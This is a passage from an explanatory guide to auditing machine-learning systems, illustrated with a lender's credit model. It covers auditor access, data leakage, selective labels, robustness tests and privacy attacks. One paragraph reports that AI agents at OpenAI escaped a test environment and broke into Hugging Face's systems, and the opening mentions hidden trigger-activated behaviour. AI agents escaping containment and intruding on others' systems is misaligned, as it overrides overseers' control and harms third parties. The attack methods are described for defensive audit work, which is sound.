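- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors can miss rare failures, including hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.
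- Auditors cannot examine components separately. For example, they cannot tell whether a model is harmless or a filter is catching its harmful outputs.
- A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased, and developers who know the tests can adjust its behaviour to pass them.
- Explanations inferred from inputs and outputs are often misleading about causes.
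- The results say little about how to correct a fault.

Casper and colleagues add that queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot prove that none does. Internal access can provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. If the auditor cannot work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the chatbot is unlikely to be adapting its answers to that user's views.

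In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor replies that an audit should establish whether people are being harmed, and that engineers should find the cause. On this view, a model's reasoning does not matter as long as the model consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. The auditor also rejects the first objection, arguing that real audits use all available historical data instead of invented inputs.

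This dispute is partly about what "black-box" means. Historical records of how a system treated people provide more than the query-only access that Casper and colleagues criticise, and Koshiyama and colleagues note that some authors call even level 4 "black-box". The auditor is right that such records are enough to measure an impact ratio. But they cover only past applicants, and a model with faulty reasoning may fail when different people apply.

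In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access helps by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each one could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, seeing the audited model's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

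The result was different when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, scoring about 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers raised this by nearly 0.2 on average. The audited models were small and had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a real lender. Still, black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditee passes on the real answers. The experiment therefore weakens the argument of Cen and Alur, who recommend black-box access as the minimum partly because of that guarantee. Watching the lender run the frozen model would be an easier safeguard than demanding the model's parameters.

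### Trade secrets and publication

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because a leak could reveal trade secrets or let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model thoroughly without taking a copy away. An interface could run the auditors' analyses on the company's servers and return only the results. The company can also disclose information in stages, letting auditors develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data before it runs them on the real ones. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest would add legal protection.

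Access can also vary within the audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and governance documents, and that only technical evaluators see model weights, in a room with no external network and no way to export data. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the audit to different auditors, so that none sees everything.

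These measures answer much but not all of the objection. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure, and that some combinations of harmless-looking outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. They also doubt that, without new legal backing, companies could enforce confidentiality on visiting auditors as well as they do on employees. Query access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used it to extract training data and imitate models. The issue is smaller for the lender because level 4 reveals customer records but not the model's design.

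Finally, the auditors and the auditee have to agree on what the auditors may publish. Lam and colleagues, who work for an audit firm, say that the results of most audits are not published, often because of confidentiality agreements. They want at least a restricted version of the results to be public. These terms should be settled before testing starts, because an auditee that has already seen a bad result has a reason to refuse publication.

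Such terms limited an investigation at OpenAI in 2026. After the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The lender's auditors could ask for better terms, under which the lender may remove customer data and details of the model's design, but the report must state all three criteria, the result for each, the auditors' level of access, and where each deletion was made.

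## What is checked in the data and the model first?

After agreeing on criteria and access with the auditee, the auditors inspect the data and the model. Later tests use the same data and model, so one fault can invalidate several results. It rarely invalidates all of them, and auditors who know which results are still valid have fewer tests to repeat.

| Fault | Later results it invalidates | What remains valid |
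|---|---|---|
| The auditee may not use some of the data | All of them, once the developers retrain without those records | Nothing about the new model |
| The recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters | Accuracy and error rates | Approval rates, the impact ratio, membership inference |
| Many incomes are missing or wrong | Accuracy, and the robustness test on stated income | Results for records with correct incomes |
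| Group membership is wrong for many people | The impact ratio and every other comparison between groups | Overall accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Some test records were also in the training data | Accuracy, error rates, robustness, membership inference | Results recalculated on clean records |
| The model uses an input that would not exist at the time of a real decision | Nearly everything | Very little |
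| The lender knows outcomes only for people it lent to | Accuracy and error rates for applicants in general | Results about past borrowers, and approval rates |
| The live system runs a different version | All of them, as evidence about the live system | A description of the tested version |

### Origin and permission

Auditors start by asking where each dataset came from, when the auditee collected it, and whether the auditee is allowed to use it to build this model. Britain's National Audit Office advises audit committees to consider the legal basis for using data as well as its fitness for purpose, according to Government Transformation's *NAO publishes good practice guidance for public sector AI adoption*. Answering these questions mostly means reading contracts and privacy notices, so it takes little effort, and it can end an audit early. If the lender bought records that it isn't allowed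 to use for credit decisions, no test result can fix that. Auditors also need the collection dates to check that the test records are later than the training records.

### What the label measures

Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. For the lender, the label is whether someone repaid, and even this depends on the definition of repayment. A borrower who misses several payments and then pays everything back could count as having repaid or not.

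A badly chosen label can let a biased model pass its tests. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with their actual costs and health.

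The software looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. At the cut-off for automatic selection, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicting cost accurately meant underestimating Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

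Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models that differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% with total cost to 26.7% with chronic conditions, which is good evidence that the label was responsible. The patients came from one hospital, but cost was a common label. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind.

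If an auditor had started with a fairness test that used cost as the outcome, the software would have passed, and testing more patients would not have changed the result. Auditors should therefore ask who assigned the labels and for what original purpose. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that labelling processes are often not fully public and may reuse historical data, so the answers may be hard to get.

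Adding more inputs does not fix a poor label, and an informative input can then do harm. For example, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic might improve a prediction of cost because distant patients get less care and so cost less. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that overlooks this risk, which is that developers should use all the data they have because an uninformative input does no harm.

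### Missing values, groups and stand-ins

Auditors count the missing values in each variable, look for impossible values such as negative incomes, and trace a sample of records back to the original application forms. They should count missing values separately for each group. Suppose stated income is missing for 2% of group A and 15% of group B, and the developers filled each gap with the average income. The model would use that average for 16 of the 800 applicants in group A and 30 of the 200 in group B. The robustness test on stated income would then partly measure how the model responds to changes in incomes that no applicant stated.

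A group can also have less data for measuring an error rate than its size suggests. Group B has 200 held-out applicants, but its false positive rate is based only on the 80 who failed to repay. Six of those 80 were false positives, a rate of 7.5%, and two more would raise it to 10%.

Group membership in the data may be estimated rather than recorded. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. US law prohibits lenders from collecting applicants' race or sex for these loans, so the platform estimated race from surnames and locations, and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues warn that such estimates may make racial disparities look significantly smaller than they are.

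Even when a protected trait is left out of the inputs, other inputs may stand in for it. The hospital software excluded race and was still biased. To look for stand-ins, auditors can train a small model to guess each applicant's group from the lender's other inputs. Always guessing group A would be right 80% of the time, so if the model is right 90% of the time, those inputs contain information about the group. Income may differ between groups and still be a sound basis for a lending decision, so at this stage the auditors only note any stand-ins for the fairness tests.

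### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when information that would not be available for new cases raises a model's test score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first group, developers fail to keep training and test data separate. They may have no test set, choose input variables using all the records, fill in missing values in both sets together, or leave copies of the same record in both.

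The second heading covers inputs that reveal the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. For the lender, such an input would be the number of payment reminders it had sent, which exists only for people who already have a loan. The third heading covers test data that do not match the cases the claim is about, for example because they are older than the training data or leave out the difficult cases.

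Duplicates are among the easier types to find, since auditors can search for identical or nearly identical records. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 held-out applicants had also been in the training data, and the loan model got 98 of them right because it had nearly memorised them. Of its 814 correct decisions, 716 would then be about the 900 new applicants, so its accuracy on new applicants would be 79.6% instead of 81.4%. The duplicates would also distort the privacy test, because whenever the attack correctly identified one of those 100 people as being in the training data, the auditors would mark it wrong, and the model would appear to protect privacy better than it does.

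Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that had found errors in machine-learning research across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the two researchers, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields. These counts do not measure how common leakage is, because the researchers looked for reviews that had found errors. The counts are also likely to be too low, since most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers.

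To see whether leakage changes conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research that predicts civil wars. Of 12 papers that shared complete code and data, 4 contained errors, and these were the only 4 that reported complex models beating logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a write-up of the same case, reports that none of the errors was apparent from the papers' text. The researchers found them by reading the code, which is a strong reason for auditors to ask for the code and not just a description of it.

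Kapoor and Narayanan point out that leakage has also exaggerated the performance of real applications, including one that predicted child maltreatment. Commercial developers have an incentive to catch it that academics lack, since a lender loses money if its model fails on real customers. Developers can often expose leakage by running a model on a small number of live cases, where the leaked information is missing.

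### Applicants the lender turned away

Suppose the lender gave loans to all 1,000 held-out applicants under its earlier policy and refused another 500 people in the same period, 400 in group A and 100 in group B. Nobody knows whether those 500 would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions determined which cases have known outcomes.

Applicants missing from a lender's repayment data can be much worse risks than those in it. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data on small loans in Spain from the online lender Monedo, which had accepted 39,579 applicants, rejected 18,047 and approved another 1,967 at random. Among accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% in the random sample. When the researchers evaluated a model on accepted applicants only, their estimate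 of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. When they also included rejected applicants, repeatedly simulating their outcomes from estimated risks, the estimate was off by 0.01.

The auditors can still run the loan model on the 500 refused applications. Suppose it approves 80 from group A and 15 from group B. The approval rates over all 1,500 applicants are then 560 out of 1,200 (46.7%) for group A and 105 out of 300 (35%) for group B, and the impact ratio is still 0.75. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a comparison of approval rates does not depend on who repays.

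The model's accuracy for all applicants depends on whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, which the auditors don't know. The model made 814 correct decisions about the borrowers and between 0 and 500 about the people refused, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 54.3% to 87.6%. The true positive rate could be between 50.9% and 82.5% in group A and between 41.0% and 73.3% in group B. Because these ranges overlap, the auditors cannot be certain that the gap between the groups holds for all applicants. The extremes are unlikely, since they would require, for instance, that everyone refused by both the lender and the model would have repaid. But the auditors can narrow the ranges only by making assumptions, which they should state.

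Comparing the model with the old policy gives a clearer answer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains how to do this, drawing on earlier work for a company that made very small loans. If the model and the loan officer both refuse an applicant, they are both right or both wrong, so the unknown outcome cannot affect which is more accurate. The comparison is uncertain only for applicants whom the officer refused and the model would approve.

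In the loan example, the model would approve 95 applicants whom the old policy refused. Among the 1,000 borrowers, the model was right 814 times and the old policy, which approved them all, 680 times. If all 95 would have defaulted, the model's lead shrinks from 134 correct decisions to 39, and if all would have repaid, it grows to 229. Over the 1,500 applicants, the model is therefore between 2.6 and 15.3 percentage points more accurate than the old policy, whatever the missing outcomes are. The lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, as Monedo did, but this costs money and leaves some people with debts they cannot repay.

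The problem gets worse once the model is in use, because the lender's new records will show outcomes only for people the model approved. The true positive rate in those records is therefore 100% for both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups' rates is then always zero, so a zero gap is not evidence of equal treatment.

### The model's objective, code and reported results

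Auditors begin inspecting the model by comparing its objective function with its intended use. A lending model trained to maximise profit, for example, might reject reliable borrowers who repay early and so pay little interest, so it would be a mistake to judge its score as a probability of repayment. The auditors also check whether the lender would have each input when it makes the decision. They read the code to see whether the developers separated the training and test records before filling in missing values or choosing inputs, and they record the software versions and settings.

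The auditors then rerun the frozen model on the 1,000 held-out applicants and should get exactly 814 correct decisions. Any other number means the records, the code or the model differ from those behind the lender's report. Retraining the model from scratch is a harder check and may give slightly different results, because training often involves random choices. A reproduced number can still be wrong. For example, rerunning the original code of the 4 faulty civil-war papers would repeat their errors.

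The auditor next compares the model with a simple baseline. Approving everybody would be right 68% of the time, but a small statistical model is harder to beat. Suppose logistic regression using only income, existing debt and past missed payments is right 80.5% of the time. The lender's model would then make 9 more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants, which may not justify a system that is harder to explain. This comparison should follow the leakage check, because Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex civil-war models tended to exploit spurious patterns more easily than the simple ones.

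Auditors also check calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. Among applicants with a score of 0.9, about 90% should repay. Of the 570 applicants the loan model approved, 532 repaid, or 93.3%. If their average score was 0.85, the model underestimates their chance of repaying, and the lender's threshold may exclude people the lender meant to include. Auditors should repeat the check within narrow bands of scores and for each group, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average.

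### Whether the tested model is the one in use

To check that the model they tested is the one in live use, auditors can compare a hash of the tested file with a hash of the file on the lender's live servers. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so the two should match. The auditors should also compare the decision threshold and the code that prepares applications.

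The live system might still load a different model file. To check, the auditors can take 200 recent applications at random from the lender's logs, run the frozen model on them, and compare the scores with those in the logs. If the live system scored 2% of applicants differently, the sample would include at least one of them 98% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The check assumes that the lender has not falsified the logs, and the lender could change the model the next day. Ordinary behavioural tests are weaker still. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests for known threats cannot verify that the model in service is the expected version.

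Secure hardware can link the audit more firmly to the model customers use. In the scheme proposed in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the audit runs in an isolated part of a computer, which publishes a signed statement tying the model's hash to the audit result. When customers later use the model, the hardware checks the hash and stops if it does not match. This protects the model but not necessarily the other parts of the system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists ensuring that additional filters stay attached to a deployed model as an unsolved problem.

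### When the auditee withholds the training data

Auditors who do not have the training data cannot search it for duplicates or count the people from each group. A fresh test set can partly make up for this. Loans made after the lender finished training the model, for example, cannot have been in the training data. If accuracy fell from 81.4% on the old records to 76% on the new ones, leakage would be one possible explanation and a weaker economy would be another.

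Auditors can also build a substitute model. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited shared its input variables but withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. To check the platform's own model for the same errors, they used each loan's interest rate as a stand-in for the missing score. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made the same errors. Obermeyer and colleagues did not have the hospital software's national training data, so they worked from its inputs, scores and later outcomes at one hospital.

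The auditee can also run the auditors' calculations itself and prove that it did so correctly. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, which the auditors can check without seeing the data or the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies such proofs to software audits, and *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes them for fair-lending statistics at banks. According to *ZK-SR117*, an earlier system called FairZK can already prove fairness statistics for models with tens of millions of parameters, which should be enough for most loan models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that proofs for large language models still require too much computation to be practical. A proof of the calculation also doesn't establish that the records are accurate or the label sensible, so it would still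 be valid if the lender's income figures were wrong.

If the lender refuses all of this, the auditors can at least ask for written answers about leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan provide a form with 21 questions, and *reforms* (2023), a broader checklist that 19 researchers agreed on, has 32. The answers are weak evidence because nobody can verify them without the code and data. But a precise written claim, such as that no applicant appears in both the training and test sets, is easier to challenge later than no answer.

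## How are robustness and privacy tested?

After inspecting the data and the model, auditors test how the system behaves. A robustness test changes the system's inputs or operating conditions and measures how much its behaviour gets worse. A privacy test measures what someone could learn from the model about its training data or its design. In both tests, auditors often act as attackers, so the results depend on how good their attacks are as well as on the system.

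### The robustness claim

The lender's robustness criterion requires the frozen loan model to stay at least 78% accurate when the auditors randomly raise or lower stated income by 5%.

Whether the errors are random matters as much as the 5% limit on their size. Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, distinguish average performance from worst-case performance, where an imagined adversary picks the most damaging change allowed, and both from performance on unseen data that differ from the training data for natural reasons. A loan model might tolerate most 5% errors in income and still fail when an applicant chooses the error deliberately.

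### Natural changes

Natural changes are those not intended to make the model fail, such as a typing error, a missing field or a blurred photograph. Auditors introduce them into held-out records and run the model again.

Suppose the lender's auditors do this with stated income, and 60 of the 1,000 decisions change between approval and refusal. Of these, 40 go from correct to wrong and 20 from wrong to correct. Accuracy falls from 81.4% to 79.4%, so the model meets the criterion.

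| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Decisions that flip | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Share of decisions that flip | 4.5% | 12% | 6% |
| Correct decisions that become wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions that become correct | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Accuracy before the change | 82% | 79% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy after the change | 81% | 73% | 79.4% |

The model is less robust for group B than for group A, which the average does not show. A small error in income is almost three times as likely to change the decision for someone in group B, and accuracy falls by six percentage points in that group, compared with one point in group A. The model would have failed if the criterion had required 78% accuracy in each group. Since the criterion covered only overall accuracy, the auditors should report a pass and record the difference as a separate finding. The difference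 may be because more applicants in group B have scores close to the decision threshold, which the auditors can check by counting them.

Random errors and deliberate manipulation can push a lender's decisions in opposite directions. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested three types of model on 396,030 loans from the American platform Lending Club. To simulate random errors, they replaced some of the values in applications with extreme ones. All three models then predicted more defaults, which mainly hurts good applicants because more of them are wrongly classed as likely to default. When they instead altered applications to make defaulters look safe, the models predicted fewer defaults, which mainly costs the lender money.

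### Data from another period or population

Auditors can also test the model on real records from a later year, another region or a different type of customer. Ordinary held-out data often come from the same period as the training data, and *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that a model can do well on them and still fail on later data. It proposes a grid with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period, which shows how performance changes as the gap between them widens.

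In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. Shifting all predictions by one constant, so that their average matched the new default rate, removed much of the mismatch. An audit that measured only ranking would miss this loss of calibration, which affects which borrowers a lender approves if it uses a fixed risk threshold.

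Shoeibi and colleagues also fixed their thresholds before interpreting any results. They then tested what changes their method could detect, a limit that few robustness tests report so clearly. They artificially changed the link between borrowers' characteristics and default by altering between 1.5% and 9.2% of the labels on the 2016 loans. The method responded only to the larger changes, so they could not rule out a subtle real change.

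Other recent studies have found losses of varying size on shifted data. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports somewhat lower scores for three default models on borrowers from a later period. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on three datasets, one of them on home-equity credit. The loss in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift. It was largest when the models predicted lead in children's blood for households at a different level of poverty.

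*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared language models trained on text from different years and found that their prediction error grew with the number of years between the training text and the test text. The error grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. Recent test results are therefore a better guide than old ones to how a language model will perform next year.

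A shifted-data test has the advantage that the change really happened, but it covers only changes in the records. If the lender has no data from a recession, the auditors cannot use this test to find out how its model would perform in one.

### Worst-case inputs within a bound

In a worst-case test, auditors search for the change that does the most damage without exceeding a set size. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give the standard formulation. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with those used for privacy below, it is:

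max L(f(x + d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ r

Here x is the original input, y is the correct outcome, d is the change to x, and f is the model. The loss L measures how wrong the model's prediction is. The size of the change, ‖d‖, must not exceed the bound r. For a single input such as income, the size is the amount of the change. For many inputs, it is often the largest change to any one of them.

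The loan example has only one input to change, so the search is easy. If the model's score never falls as stated income rises, the auditors only have to try the two extremes, 5% lower and 5% higher, for each applicant. A borderline decision can flip only when income moves in one direction, and the random test picked that direction about half the time, so trying both should flip about twice as many decisions. Suppose it flips 120, of which 80 were correct. The model is then right about 734 of the 1,000 applicants for any income error of up to 5%. Researchers call this figure, 73.4%, the robust accuracy. The model therefore scores 79.4% when the errors are random and 73.4% when they are as damaging as possible, and only the first figure is above 78%.

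With dozens of inputs, nobody can try every combination. A common method, projected gradient descent, works in small steps:

1. The auditors calculate how a small change to each input would affect the loss.
2. They move the inputs slightly in the direction that increases it.
3. If the total change is now larger than the bound, they pull it back to the limit.
4. They repeat this, for example 20 times in Jung and Szyller's experiments and 40 times in those of Niewzwaag and colleagues.

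This requires access to the model's internal calculations. Chen and Das point out that an attacker without this access can still make progress by repeatedly changing an input and watching the output.

The changes also have to be ones that a real person could make. Niewzwaag and colleagues altered only details that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan. Under the most damaging attack, the accuracy of one of their models, a transformer, fell from 82.4% to 77.4%, while the share of defaulters it identified fell from 75.9% to 50.5%. Because most borrowers repay, a model can miss another quarter of defaulters with little effect on its accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks do not fully reflect the limits on real fraud, such as lenders' checks on applicants' claims.

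Developers often defend a model by adding attacked examples to its training data, a method called adversarial training. The same study shows why auditors should then test the model with other attacks as well. Training a neural network on examples altered by projected gradient descent raised its AUC against that attack from 0.872 to 0.959, higher than the 0.901 that the undefended network scored on unaltered applications. Manipulated applications should not be easier to classify than unaltered ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this result to the attack shifting the inputs by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Against random corruption, the defended network scored 0.854 and the undefended one 0.855, so the defence did not help.

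A worst-case test averages over applicants, which can hide the weakest cases. Jung and Szyller looked for such cases in image classifiers by planting "canaries" in the training data. They took images close to a decision boundary, gave each one the wrong label that a model considered most likely, and trained a defended model on the result. They then searched for small changes to the canaries that would make the model return to the correct label. With one standard defence, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of normal images, while the search succeeded on 91.1% of the canaries that the model had learned.

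That comparison shows that a defended model can be much easier to attack in some regions than it is on average. It does not mean that 91% of real images are vulnerable, because the canaries had false labels and the researchers selected them for weakness. The method is demanding because the auditors must be able to alter the training data and retrain the model.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the prediction for a particular input stays the same under every change within the bound:

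f(x + d) = y, for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ r

For the loan model, testing a decision with income 5% lower and 5% higher can certify that it is stable. The score never falls as income rises, so a decision that is the same at both extremes is the same everywhere in between. The 880 decisions that did not flip are therefore certified against income errors of up to 5%. The certificate does not guarantee that a decision is correct, and 146 of the 880 are wrong. It also does not cover errors in existing debt or income errors above 5%.

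More complex models need special methods. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. The guarantee holds with a stated probability. In interval bound propagation, developers calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce and train the model to keep the output range narrow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the bounds guaranteed by randomised smoothing are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the calculations require a lot of computing power.

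Certified claims are easier to refute than claims about robust accuracy. As Jung and Szyller explain, one counterexample within the bound disproves a certificate. A claim of 90% robust accuracy allows for failures, so a single counterexample does not contradict it. Auditors therefore have good reason to run a worst-case search before attempting certification. If the search finds a change within the bound that flips an applicant's decision, no certificate for that applicant is possible, and the auditors can skip the more demanding calculation.

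| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Acceptable average behaviour under the changes applied | Other changes, weaker groups and deliberate manipulation |
| Shifted data | Acceptable behaviour after one real change of period or population | Changes that are not in the available records |
| Worst-case search | The attacks used found few failures within the bound | Failures that a better attack would find |
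| Certified bound | No change within the bound can alter the certified predictions | Larger or different changes, and whether the predictions are right |

### What a robustness audit should contain

In a robustness audit, auditors must also judge whether the test results are adequate evidence for the claim. To find out what this requires, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from them. For example, auditors should state which conditions they excluded, check the test data for errors, and limit their conclusion if a lack of time or computing power reduced the testing.

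The researchers then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the list. Only 8.31% replied, and 128 responses were usable. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components that another organisation supplies. For example, if the lender buys credit histories from an outside company, its auditors should consider how a change in that service would affect decisions, and say what they could not inspect.

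The survey is better evidence that the listed requirements are reasonable than that they are useful. Every requirement received at least 72% agreement, so the ratings do little to separate essential requirements from desirable ones. Respondents probably also think more highly of robustness auditing than people who didn't reply. Most importantly, nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits. Some comments are more informative than the ratings, such as one respondent's warning against overburdening low-risk systems and another's view that dashboards are optional.

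One requirement on the list is to compare robustness across relevant groups, because overall results can hide weaker performance in some of them. If the lender's auditors had followed it when they wrote the income criterion, they would have set a minimum accuracy for group B.

### What privacy attacks reveal

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing attacks and defences, and describes several ways to extract information from a model. The four below differ in what the attacker learns.

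| Attack | What it reveals | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | That a named person once borrowed from this lender |
| Attribute inference | A hidden characteristic that is not among the model's inputs | An applicant's sex or ethnicity |
| Reconstruction | The average training record of a given class, or sometimes an individual record | The typical finances of past customers who defaulted |
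| Model extraction | How the model behaves, through a copy trained on its outputs | A working imitation of the lender's model |

Model extraction does not necessarily expose anyone's personal data. Waheed and colleagues class it as a security risk, whereas Koshiyama and colleagues list it under privacy. It can also make other attacks easier. A fraudster with a good copy of the loan model could search for the most profitable false income to claim without sending the lender any suspicious applications.

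The lender's privacy criterion covers only membership inference, so a pass would be little evidence that the model resists the other three attacks. Membership inference works because models behave differently on records from their training data. For example, a model may be unusually confident about the outcomes of past customers. The attacker calculates a score for each record from the model's behaviour and guesses that records that score above a cut-off were in the training data.

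Suppose the auditors run this attack on 1,000 training records and the 1,000 held-out applicants. It flags 100 of the training records as training data, a true positive rate of 10%, and 10 of the held-out applicants, a false positive rate of 1%. The attack is therefore right about 1,090 of the 2,000 records, or 54.5%. The criterion allows up to 55%, so the model passes.

Yet 100 of the 110 people flagged were in the training data, so when the attack flags someone, it is right 91% of the time. The attack looks harmless on average because it doesn't work against the other 900 customers. Jung and Szyller describe the same problem in early privacy research, where average success rates underestimated the risk until researchers began examining unusual records that an attack could identify with high confidence. A better criterion for the lender would limit the true positive rate at a false positive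 rate of 1%, which is one of the measures in the library by Waheed and colleagues.

The harm the attack could do depends on whom the attacker is asking about. In a list of 10,000 people of whom only 100 were in the training data, it would flag about 10 of those 100 along with 99 others, so only 9% of the people flagged would have been in the training data. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person was a customer would learn much more.

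The two sets of records must also be comparable. If the held-out applicants all applied a year later than the people in the training data, the attack might be detecting when people applied rather than whether their records were used in training. Later records are best for testing accuracy, but for membership inference the auditors need records that developers left out at random from the same period as the training data.

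### Differential privacy and the audit bound

Some developers train models with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. The definition of this limit, differential privacy, appears in *PrivacyGuard* (2025):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomized training procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. Under the definition, including a person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0 and δ is negligible, the record makes almost no difference. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and if ε is 5, it is about 148, which is a weak guarantee.

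A common way to achieve this is to limit each record's influence on every training step and then add random noise. Developers first used the method on images and tables, and Waheed and colleagues have since used it while adapting a language model with three billion parameters. Their experiment shows that private training is feasible at that size, though such a defence can make a model more or less vulnerable to unrelated risks.

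Auditors can test a claimed ε with a membership attack. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the necessary bound directly from the definition. Let S be all the results that lead the attack to answer "this record was in the training data". When the record was in the data, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). When it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives:

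TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Rearranging gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If δ is close to 0, an attack with a 10% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate implies that ε is at least ln(0.10 / 0.01) = ln 10, or about 2.3. This figure does not account for sampling error, which auditors allow for by using cautious estimates of both rates. The same argument applied to records that the attack classifies as absent gives a bound of only ln(0.99 / 0.90), or about 0.1. Auditors use the larger of the two bounds.

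If the lender had claimed an ε of 1, the attack's true positive rate at 1% false positives could be no higher than about 2.7%, so a well-measured 10% would refute the claim. If it had claimed an ε of 4, the rate could be as high as 55%, so the auditors would have learned very little from a result of 10%. According to *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026), an audit like this can provide evidence of a violation but is "never a certificate of privacy when unsuccessful".

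The definition concerns the training procedure, so a thorough audit has to repeat the training. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the steps:

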